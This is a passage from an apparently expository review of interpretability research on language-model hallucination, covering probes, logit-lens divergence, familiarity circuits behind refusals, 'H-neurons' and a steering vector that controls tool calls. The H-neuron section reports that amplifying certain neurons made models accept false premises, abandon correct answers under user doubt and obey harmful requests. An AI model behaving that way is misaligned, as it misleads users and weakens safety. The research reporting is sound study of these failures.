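CKA compares two models and takes no account of whether any particular reply was right. To compare good and bad replies, Yin and colleagues used only the mathematics-trained model. They collected activations from correct and hallucinated responses and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart, separately for each layer and component. The discrimination score is the classifier's accuracy minus 0.5:

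score = (number of runs classified correctly / number of runs) − 0.5

A score of 0 corresponds to guessing between two equally common classes, and 0.5 is perfect. Yin and colleagues measured four components in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after each is added. From layer 20 of 28 onwards, the residual stream scored above 0.14. Attention outputs averaged 0.02 and MLP outputs 0.04.

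A score of 0.14 means that the classifier was right only 64% of the time, even at the layers that the paper singles out. Attention and MLP outputs gave accuracies of about 52% and 54%. The late residual stream therefore contains some information about whether a reply is hallucinated, but a linear classifier can recover only a modest amount of it.

The paper omits two details needed to interpret the 64% accuracy. The first is the share of runs that were hallucinated. If it was 64%, a classifier that ignored the activations and always answered "hallucinated" would also score 0.14. The second is whether the test runs were separate from the training runs. The formula counts correct classifications over the labelled dataset and does not specify a held-out set. Because each state contains 3,584 numbers, an unrestricted classifier could memorise a few hundred runs.

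The low scores for attention and MLP outputs make the crudest versions of both problems unlikely. A classifier that could always predict the larger class should not average 52% unless the classes were nearly equal or the researchers had weighted them. A classifier that had memorised its training runs would have scored close to 0.5 everywhere. Something must have limited the fit, such as a test set, a penalty on large weights, or a much larger number of runs. The explanation matters because a score of 64% would be a weak but real signal on new runs but could be no signal on the training runs.

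### Does the signal build up across layers?

Yin and colleagues interpret the contrast between the blocks and the residual stream as a sign that small differences accumulate. No single block behaves very differently in hallucinated runs, but the residual stream adds up the blocks' outputs, and by the late layers the sum differs noticeably.

Simple addition could produce the observed pattern, without a fault in any particular layer and without later layers amplifying the error. Suppose that each MLP output separates the two groups with 54% accuracy, that the difference always points in the same direction, and that the noise in each output is independent. Adding k outputs multiplies the difference between the groups by k but the noise by only √k, so about 13 outputs are enough to reach 64% accuracy, and the residual stream at layer 20 contains 20 of them. However, the same pattern would appear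 for almost any property that many blocks contribute to, including harmless ones such as the tone of the reply.

Another difficulty is the token at which the researchers recorded the activations. The paper compares correct and hallucinated responses to "identical queries", which is a good control because a classifier cannot succeed by recognising the type of request. However, two runs on the same prompt can differ only after the model has sampled different tokens. The activations must therefore come from the reply, where one run may already contain "I'll use the tool" and the other "I don't have access". A classifier could tell the runs apart from these words. The late-layer signal would then be partly a result of the hallucination and would not show what started it.

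The paper also gives no discrimination scores for the original model. Without reasoning RL, the model's residual stream might show the same rise after layer 20. In that case, the rise would be a general feature of how this model produces text, and training would have changed only how often it hallucinates.

### How the claims changed between versions

Yin and colleagues released an earlier version of the paper in October 2025. Their 2026 version, published at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, has nearly the same experiments on activations but more cautious claims about causes.

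| Subject | October 2025 | ACL 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL and hallucination | The experiments demonstrate a causal relationship | Better reasoning is consistently accompanied by more hallucination |
| Low CKA on tool requests | Explains why mathematics training increases tool hallucination | Co-occurs with the increase |
| Late residual stream | The place where small differences turn into hallucinations | The place where a linear classifier separates the responses best |
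| Gradual accumulation | The scores suggest that hallucination arises this way | The scores are consistent with this |
| Formula for the discrimination score | Accuracy | Accuracy minus 0.5 |
| Average score, attention and MLP outputs | 0.06 and 0.07 | 0.02 and 0.04 |

The new formula corrects a mistake. Under the old one, a score of 0.14 would have meant 14% accuracy, far worse than guessing. The averages for attention and MLP outputs also fell between versions, while the figure for the residual stream remained "above 0.14", which widens the gap between them. The ACL version does not explain the lower averages.

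The ACL version keeps some strong wording. A heading states that reasoning RL "destabilizes tool pathways", and the text describes the CKA result as confirming the hypothesis. The limitations section is more careful, acknowledging that the activation analysis "does not yet provide a complete causal account" of why better reasoning disturbs the processing of tool requests.

Researchers could supply part of that account by testing whether the early-layer changes cause the late-layer ones. CKA is lowest in the early and middle layers, while the discrimination score is highest in the late ones, but Yin and colleagues do not connect the two findings. An experiment could patch early hidden states from the original model into the trained one while it processes a tool request. If this removed both the hallucination and the late-layer difference, the early drift would be a plausible cause of both.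 Yin and colleagues did not change any activations, so their evidence shows only an association.

### Between layers of one run: projection onto the vocabulary

A different way to study late layers needs only one model and one run. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into token probabilities, but researchers can apply the same conversion to the hidden state at any layer *l*:

p(l) = softmax(W h(l))

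W is the matrix that turns a hidden state into one logit per token. The technique is known as the logit lens, and its output is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far this prediction p is from the last layer's prediction q:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ),  where m = (p + q)/2

*Beyond Entropy* (2026), which uses the measure to study how models reason, notes that it is symmetric and always lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693). Its values are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

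Suppose only two tokens are possible. An earlier layer gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the last layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The midpoint m is (0.75, 0.25), and the two sums are:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.054

0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.072

Their average is about 0.063 nats. The preferred token is the same at both layers, so this divergence reflects only growing confidence. If the last layer had instead given probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the preferred token would have changed, but the divergence would have been only 0.020. A large divergence therefore means that the probabilities changed a lot, whether or not the preferred token did.

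The projection is also imperfect because training fits W to the last hidden state, and earlier layers may store the same information in a form that W does not convert well. Some of the divergence may therefore come from a change of format between layers.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, were early to apply this measure to hallucination. They asked LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model, who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and when. For easy tokens, such as "was" or words copied from the question, layers from the middle onward diverged very little from the last layer. For the name Wole Soyinka and the year 1986, the divergence was still very high in the last few layers. Chuang and colleagues suggested that earlier layers base their prediction on what sounds plausible, and late layers add factual knowledge to it.

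Their method, decoding by contrasting layers, amplifies what the late layers add. For each token, the software finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's, and scores each candidate by

ln(probability at the last layer / probability at the earlier layer)

Only candidates with at least a tenth of the top candidate's final probability are eligible, since a ratio between two tiny probabilities would be unreliable. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. An earlier layer gives Seattle 0.5 and Olympia 0.1, and the last layer gives Seattle 0.5 and Olympia 0.4. The ordinary prediction is Seattle, which is wrong. The ratios of last-layer to earlier-layer probability are 1 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia, so contrasting the layers gives Olympia a probability of 80%.

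On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 26.9% to 40.8% for LLaMA-7B and from 34.8% to 49.2% for LLaMA-65B. However, LLaMA-33B did slightly worse on one multiple-choice version of the test, and LLaMA-7B did slightly worse on GSM8K. These models are old, and better answers do not prove that knowledge enters in the late layers, but the result made late-layer divergence a popular measurement.

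### The Reasoning Score

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, turned the same divergence into a measure of how deeply a model reasons. They were interested in models that write out long chains of reasoning, which can be coherent and persuasive but wrong. An earlier version, *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), defines the Reasoning Score of a written step as the average divergence between selected later layers and the last one:

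R(step) = average of JS(p(last), p(j)) over all tokens in the step and all selected layers j

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model, Sun and colleagues selected the even-numbered layers from 14 to 26. The score is higher when the later layers are still revising the prediction. A low score means the prediction had largely settled by the middle of the model, which they take as a sign of shallow pattern-matching.

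They tested this reading on 300 GSM8K mathematics problems, adding an irrelevant remark to each, and used GPT-4o to judge which reasoning steps the remark had misled. Those steps had significantly lower Reasoning Scores than the others, even though all of them came from solutions with correct final answers. This supports the reading, but misled steps may also differ in simpler ways, such as copying more words from the question. Chuang and colleagues had found that predictions of copied words settle in early layers.

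Very high scores were also associated with errors. In hallucinated chains of reasoning, Sun and colleagues identified places where the score jumped from one step to the next and ended above a cut-off. The step after the jump, which they call overthinking, was wrong more often than the step before it. However, they searched only chains that ended in an error, so the comparison cannot show that a high score predicts errors in general.

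To detect hallucinations, they used a weighted sum of four quantities: the average Reasoning Score, its fluctuation in the first half of the steps, the attention from late steps to earlier steps with unusual scores, and the correlation between the score and the model's uncertainty about its own words. They tested the detector on ReTruthQA, a dataset they built from mathematics, science and multi-hop questions, the last of which require several facts to answer. A chain counted as hallucinated if, from some step onwards, more than 90% of 16 fresh continuations failed. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucinated chain a higher score than a random truthful one.

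| Model | Questions | AUROC | Weight of the average Reasoning Score | Quantity with the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Mathematics | 0.80 | 0 | Early fluctuation |
| 7B | Science | 0.65 | 0 | Early fluctuation |
| 7B | Multi-hop | 0.74 | 0 | Attention to unusual steps |
| 14B | Mathematics | 0.73 | 0 | Attention to unusual steps |
| 14B | Science | 0.76 | 0 | Attention to unusual steps |
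| 14B | Multi-hop | 0.73 | 1 | Average Reasoning Score |

In five of the six cases, the best detector did not use the average Reasoning Score. Late-layer divergence still contributed indirectly, because the fluctuation and attention measures depend on it. But the amount of late revision in a chain was usually a poor predictor of whether the chain was wrong, and changes from step to step were more informative.

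The detector's lead over other methods is uncertain. On mathematics questions with the 7B model, it scored 0.80 and the best alternative scored 0.75. The dataset has only 57 mathematics questions, and with one truthful and one hallucinated chain for each, the standard error of such a score is about 0.04. On science questions with the same model, GPT-4o did better just by reading the chain, scoring 0.70 against the detector's 0.65.

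Sun and colleagues also added the Reasoning Score to the reward in reinforcement learning, with a cap to discourage overthinking. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way solved 78.8% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test, compared with 77.0% after ordinary training. MATH500 measures accuracy, so this result does not directly show that the model hallucinated less.

### Late revision and correct answers

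Other work links late revision with correct answers. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded the first layer at which each token's prediction came within a fixed divergence of the final layer's prediction. They called a token "deep-thinking" if this happened only in roughly the last 15% of layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. They calculated the share of such tokens in each response for eight versions of open reasoning models on four mathematics and science tests.

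Responses with a larger share were usually more accurate. The correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69, compared with −0.59 for response length. These figures are less precise than they look, because Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, so each correlation is based on only five points. The correlation was negative in 2 of the 32 combinations of model and test, including −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on one mathematics competition.

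This makes it risky to treat divergence in the late layers as a sign of hallucination. Yin et al. found that correct and hallucinated runs differ most there, but that doesn't show how much either kind of run changes from layer to layer. A model may make a large revision in the last few layers when it produces a correct name or date, and may settle early on an invented address because it follows a familiar pattern. Chuang et al., Sun et al. and Chen et al. all studied written answers, so their results don't show whether a model settles early or late when it invents a tool.

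## The case for an internal cause: circuits and neurons behind factual hallucination

Measures of divergence can show that correct and hallucinated runs differ inside a model, but not that the difference causes the error. In work on factual questions, researchers have tested for causes by changing features that track whether a name is familiar. These changes made models invent answers to questions they would normally decline, and decline a question they would normally answer wrongly. The experiments are the best evidence that a factual hallucination can be traced to an identifiable event inside the model.

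### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. The model's output was an apology for not finding a record of him. But when given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball".

The researchers built an attribution graph for the first token of the apology to find out what produced it. Features related to sport raised the scores of sports names, but a stronger group, labelled "can't answer", raised the score of the apology. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt directly activated this group, which suggests that the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further.

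When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated a group of features for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. On this account, the model answers a question when familiarity with the subject suppresses refusal.

Familiarity can also switch off the refusal by mistake. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined. The known-entity features were inactive for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not reliably name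 one of his papers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the default input to the "can't answer" features is 5, the known-entity features subtract from it, and the model declines to answer if the total is above 2. The total cannot fall below zero.

| Question | Default input | Known-entity features | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | 5 | 0 | 5 | Declines |
| Jordan's sport | 5 | −8 | 0 | Gives the right answer |
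| Karpathy's paper | 5 | −4 | 1 | Gives a wrong answer |
| Karpathy's paper, with known-entity features halved | 5 | −2 | 3 | Declines |

The last row corresponds to a real experiment, in which Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the known-entity features on the Karpathy question. The "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. Activating the known-answer features instead made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess, and hallucinate about Batson. Removing the suspected state therefore stopped an error and adding it caused errors, as a causal explanation requires.

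However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Interesting effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activations, so Lindsey and colleagues believe they have found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy reply is also a single case, and they do not estimate how many of the model's hallucinations arise this way.

Whether the model declines to answer depends on several inputs besides familiarity, some of them unrelated to missing knowledge. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes a test in which the prompt gave the same model the role of a preschool student. Asked for the square root of 27, the model replied that it didn't know, although without the role it correctly answered 3√3. Features for role-playing a child and a feature for hard problems both contributed to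 the "I don't know" response. The difficulty feature was also active when the role was a graduate student, but the model then answered correctly, so this feature could not cause a refusal by itself. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschool persona answered, and activating it there made a refusal more likely.

### Familiarity in other models

One objection is that Lindsey and colleagues traced a single model on prompts they had selected, and that attribution graphs leave most prompts unexplained. The team presents its examples as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is common. However, other researchers have found similar signals in other models, using different methods and larger sets of names.

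Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the cases in between. They then used sparse autoencoders to examine the hidden state at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

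separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05) for unknown names. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. To find features that work across all four types of name, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score among the types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The top feature for unknown names was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

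On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline nearly every time. Removing that direction from everything the model writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent details about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so they may have created unnatural states.

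*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger effect in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Before any intervention, the model declined 24% of questions about well-known names and 81% of those about real but obscure ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" at layer 30 made it decline every question about well-known names, and steering towards "familiar" stopped it from declining questions about obscure or made-up names.

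The same study found that, without any intervention, familiarity predicted which well-known athletes the model would decline to discuss. The familiarity signal was usually weaker for those athletes, with an AUROC of 0.955. There were only seven such refusals, so the confidence interval runs from 0.88 to 1. For unknown and made-up names, familiarity did not predict which questions the model would decline, but a separate signal in the late layers did.

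These studies confirm that familiarity affects refusals in several models, but not the full circuit found in Claude, in which known-entity features inhibit a default refusal. They also provide more evidence about refusals than about wrong answers. To study wrong answers directly, Ferrando and colleagues excluded questions the model declined and looked for features that separated correct answers from errors. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best feature was at layer 13 of 18 and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. A feature like this may reflect whether the model can recall a fact rather than whether its answer is true.

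### Where recall can fail

A missing refusal explains why the model answers at all, but not why the answer is wrong. An earlier paper, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), describes factual recall in two stages. First, MLP blocks in the early and middle layers add information about the subject to the hidden states at the subject's name. Attention heads in the upper layers then select the relevant part and carry it to the position where the answer will appear.

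Either stage can fail. Suppose the question is which sport a player plays. If the MLP blocks add nothing about the sport, the attention heads have nothing to select, and the model produces a plausible guess. If the blocks add both "basketball" and "Chicago", the heads may select "Chicago". The study found both patterns by projecting the outputs of MLP and attention blocks onto the vocabulary. Compared with correct runs, the MLP blocks supplied much less information on the right answer in the first kind of error and about as much in the second.

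Ferrando and colleagues later connected these stages to familiarity. They used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry facts away from a name in Gemma 2 2B, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 20. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention, even when the name was well known, and adding the known-name direction increased it. Familiarity therefore seems to affect both whether the model answers and how much it retrieves. If the familiarity signal is wrongly low, the model may decline a question and fail to retrieve a fact it holds.

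Neither stage accounts for errors in which the prompt already contains the necessary information. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) studied ambiguous words in models with 135 million to about a billion parameters. In one prompt for Qwen3-0.6B, the word "river" made clear which kind of bank was meant. The words that best matched the hidden state were related to rivers at first but to finance in later layers, and the model gave the wrong answer. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that words that often occur together in training data pull the state away from the context. They tested this by replacing words in the prompt rather than changing the hidden states directly, so the drift could be a symptom of the error and not its cause.

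### Neurons that predict hallucination

Unlike sparse-autoencoder features, neurons are part of the model itself, so a small set of neurons behind hallucination would be a more concrete finding. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is hallucinated.

They sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. GPT-4o marked the tokens that stated the answer. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to the output of its MLP block at those tokens:

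contribution = ‖a w‖ / ‖m‖

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and m is the block's whole output. They then trained a logistic regression on these contributions with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which are more active in hallucinated answers, are the H-neurons. Gemma 3 4B had about 35 H-neurons out of 348,160 neurons.

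The table gives the accuracy of these classifiers in percent on balanced sets of new answers, where guessing would score 50. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | General knowledge | Biomedical questions | Things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
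| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

Classifiers using H-neurons beat those using random neurons in every case but one, even though they were trained only on general-knowledge questions. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the H-neuron classifier scored below chance on questions about things that do not exist. Classifiers using random neurons usually beat chance too, so information about hallucination is spread widely through the model.

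Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), followed false information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or obeyed a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. There were exceptions, such as Gemma-3-4B, which became less likely to give in to a doubtful user when the factor was large. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

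This conclusion is broader than what the experiment tested. None of the four tests measures how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary factual question. Gao and colleagues also don't report scaling random neurons for comparison.

### What happened when others tested the neurons

Two 2026 studies measured factual accuracy after scaling the activations of H-neurons, and neither found that suppressing these neurons reduces hallucination. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) set the activations to zero in three models, using 200 questions from each of six fields. The hallucination rate rose by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the activations had a smaller effect.

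*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) did find a significant effect in Gemma 3 4B, but in an unexpected direction. Setting nine H-neurons to zero lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. Doubling the H-neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. If these neurons caused hallucination, suppressing them should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged. The drop may be because the study counted refusals as wrong answers. Suppression may have replaced some lucky guesses with refusals, which would lower accuracy without increasing invented facts.

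Cavus and colleagues also questioned whether the selected neurons are special. If two neurons always make the same contribution, giving all the weight to either one produces the same predictions and L1 penalty, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected in three experiments on Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons the method left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data often produced a different set. The H-neurons are therefore better understood as a sample from a larger group that carries similar information.

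Detection generalized better than causation did, at least between sets of factual questions. A classifier that Cavus and colleagues trained on TriviaQA scored an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions. Vaddi and Vaddi found much poorer transfer across their six fields, where the average fell from 0.78 within a field to 0.56 between fields. However, five of their six tasks require the model to choose an option or a label, such as whether code is vulnerable. Errors on these tasks are often mistakes in reasoning rather than invented facts, so the poor transfer is weak evidence about whether factual hallucinations share a signal.

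Refusals may also have made detection look better than it was. Because Cavus and colleagues counted them as errors, their classifiers could succeed partly by recognising upcoming refusals. How much this matters depends on how often the model refuses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B declined 31.5% of TriviaQA questions and Qwen3-4B only 1.2%. A probe on the Llama model predicted refusals on these questions 25 percentage points more accurately than the baseline.

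### Does training explain the circuit?

Another objection is that training produces the default refusal, so the circuit may only show how training takes effect. There is good evidence that training shaped the refusal. Pretraining rewards plausible continuations, and without the chat format Claude completed the Batkin sentence with a guess. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the refusal in chat to later training that discourages such guesses.

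Pretraining seems to produce signals for familiarity and likely error, and later training seems to connect some of them to refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found their familiarity features with sparse autoencoders trained on base models, which have had only pretraining, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat versions. Gao and colleagues applied classifiers trained on chat models to the corresponding base models, and the classifiers still predicted hallucinations better than chance in all six pairs. In most models, later training had also changed the weights of H-neurons less than those of other neurons.

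The internal explanation is still needed alongside this history, because the same weights produced an invented paper for Karpathy and a refusal for Batson, and the known-entity features explain the difference. But training limits how widely the explanation applies. Qwen3-4B declined only 1.2% of general-knowledge questions, so it has little default refusal to suppress on them, and known-entity features activating by mistake are unlikely to explain most of its errors there. It declined much more often, 37.4% of the time, on questions about events after its training data ended.

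### Shared components with creative writing

If a hallucination has an internal cause, suppressing that cause may also affect useful behaviour. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers ablated one attention head, or one quarter of an MLP block, by replacing its output with its average value, and measured how much less creative the model's stories became. They then ablated the ten components that mattered most for creativity in each model, one at a time, while the model answered factual questions.

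Ablating several of these components improved accuracy more than ablating almost any of 200 randomly chosen ones. The answers stayed about the same length, so the gain did not come from shorter replies. This suggests that the model already held the right answers and that the ablated components had interfered with them. In the two-stage account of recall, this would be a failure of selection rather than a lack of knowledge. Ablating these components also differs from restoring a refusal, which prevents a wrong answer without supplying the right one.

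Steering gave similar results. Glazer and colleagues asked models for stories using the same words under two instructions, only one of which demanded originality, and used the mean difference between the hidden states as a creativity vector. Adding this vector at layer 16 of 28 in Qwen, or layer 14 of 32 in Llama, made stories more surprising and factual answers less accurate, while subtracting it had the opposite effects.

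They also calculated a hallucination vector from correct and incorrect answers and compared it with the creativity vector. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. These values are high, but a control comparison makes them weaker evidence of a link between creativity and hallucination. In Qwen, the creativity vector had a similarity of −0.46 with a vector for positive and negative film reviews, which should be unrelated. Two random vectors with that many dimensions would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Directions in this model can therefore overlap substantially for reasons largely unrelated to creativity or hallucination. For example, the creativity and hallucination vectors may be similar because creative stories and wrong answers both contain less predictable words.

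The ablation results do not depend on this comparison, and they imply that suppressing these components for every request would make the model's writing duller. Glazer and colleagues suggest separating the creative and factual modes, for example by routing the two kinds of request differently. Suppression would then apply only to factual questions, but the model or the software around it would first have to identify the type of each request.

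## The case for an internal cause: the state that decides whether to call a tool

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined factual questions by default, and a familiar name could suppress the refusal. Researchers have found the opposite default for tool calls. When a prompt includes a tool and a task, several models start a call unless something about the request suppresses it. In Qwen3-8B, Gong and colleagues traced this decision to one vector at one token, and they could start or stop calls by adding or subtracting it. This makes the vector a strong candidate for an internal cause of needless and missing calls.

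### One verb changes the decision

Gong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks and a single tool, `write_file`. The prompts came in pairs that differed in one word. One prompt might begin "Save the function body in solve.py" and the other "Explore the function body in solve.py". The model opened a tool call after an execution verb (add, build, complete, save or write) and answered in text after an analysis verb (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study). The researchers collected 500 pairs that showed this contrast, used 300 to look for the mechanism, and kept the other 200 for testing.

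They then patched hidden states from the execution run into the analysis run, one layer at a time, at either the verb or the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. Patching the verb had the stronger effect on the decision in earlier layers, while patching the last token had the stronger effect in later ones. At the input to layer 24 of 36 (counting from 0), patching the last token produced a tool call on 100% of the held-out analysis prompts.

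Twelve layers still had to run after the patch, so the result is more informative than success in the final layer or two would be. A probe could distinguish execution prompts from analysis prompts at the last token as early as layer 1, with an AUROC above 0.9. The hidden state therefore contained information about the verb long before the layer where patching it could determine whether the model called a tool.

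### The tool-call vector

To get one vector for all prompts, Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the two runs over the 300 training pairs:

μ = (1/300) Σᵢ [h(execution prompt i) − h(analysis prompt i)]

Here h is the hidden state at the input to layer 24, at the last token of the prompt. They added μ to held-out analysis prompts and subtracted it from held-out execution prompts, then measured the change in z, the average logit of the token that opens a tool call. Dividing each change by the normal gap in z between the two kinds of prompt gives the sufficiency score for adding μ and the necessity score for subtracting it.

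Without intervention, z was 32.28 on execution prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding μ raised z on analysis prompts by 7.39, so sufficiency was 7.39/7.17 = 1.03. Subtracting μ lowered z on execution prompts by 7.48, so necessity was 1.04. The first token changed in every case, so all the analysis prompts now led to a call and none of the execution prompts did.

The direction of the vector matters. In a control experiment on separate data, the researchers fitted a new vector at each of four neighbouring layers and compared it with a random vector of equal length. At layer 22, adding the fitted vector induced calls on 82% of analysis prompts, and subtracting it still left calls on 46% of execution prompts. Layer 24 was the first at which both interventions worked on every prompt. But at that layer, the random vector also induced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, which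 suggests that some of these prompts were already close to producing a call.

### Does the vector work outside coding?

To test whether the vector controlled more than the contrast between the ten verbs and one tool used to find it, Gong and colleagues tried the same direction on prompts for web search, database queries and email, with new tools and verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch". Adding it induced a tool call on all 300 prompts that the model had answered with text, and subtracting it stopped the call on all 300 prompts that had led to one. A random vector changed none of these decisions. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, because the researchers had adjusted the vector's length for each domain using other prompts from that domain, and the test prompts kept the original layout.

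The next test used requests with no verb of instruction, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting the vector at its original length stopped 93.1% of the 160 calls the model would otherwise have made. Subtracting it at 1.5 times that length stopped all of them, compared with 16.2% for a random vector.

The hardest test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The telecom conversations contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector stopped only 36.7% of calls, whereas it had stopped every call in the coding prompts. Adding it induced calls on 70.0% of turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the effect was specific to this vector.

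In the conversations, adding the vector raised the call token's logit by an average of 19.42, more than twice the rise in the coding prompts, yet 30% of the turns still began with text. A call starts only if its opening token has a higher logit than every other token, and text tokens can start with a larger lead in a long conversation. The vector therefore influences the decision in both settings, but determines it only when other influences are weak enough.

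Calls to different tools may not share a single state. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built separate vectors for running code, searching and asking the user a question. In five models, adding a tool's vector generally reduced calls, and removing that direction from the hidden state increased them. The largest reduction reported here was in Mistral-Small, which went from 1.55 code calls per mathematics problem to 0.13. The three tools involved largely different internal features. There may still be a shared state for whether to call a tool, because the vectors came from the token where the model is about to name its next action. They may therefore include information about which tool to use, a choice that *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies separately from whether to call one.

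### Calling as the default

Gong and colleagues found more evidence that analysis verbs such as "discuss" suppress a tool call the model was already likely to make than that execution verbs such as "write" create a signal to make one. With neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process", the average probability of a call was 0.85. Execution verbs raised it to 0.999, and analysis verbs cut it to 0.008. This high default probability depends on the scaffold, above all the format template. When the researchers removed the scaffold, execution verbs led to no calls.

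To see how the verbs have this effect, they measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt were along μ at each layer. The gap stayed near zero for the first fifteen layers and grew sharply in layers 20 to 23, mostly through MLP blocks. They used transcoders to split the output of these blocks into features, and scored each feature by its contribution to the gap:

contribution = (mean activation on execution prompts − mean activation on analysis prompts) × (the feature's projection onto μ)

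A feature can widen the gap between execution and analysis prompts by pushing execution prompts towards a call or by pushing analysis prompts away from one. As an invented example of the second case, suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on execution prompts and 5 on analysis prompts, and its projection onto μ is −0.5. Its contribution is (1 − 5) × (−0.5) = 2, which is positive because the feature pushes analysis prompts further from a call than it pushes execution prompts.

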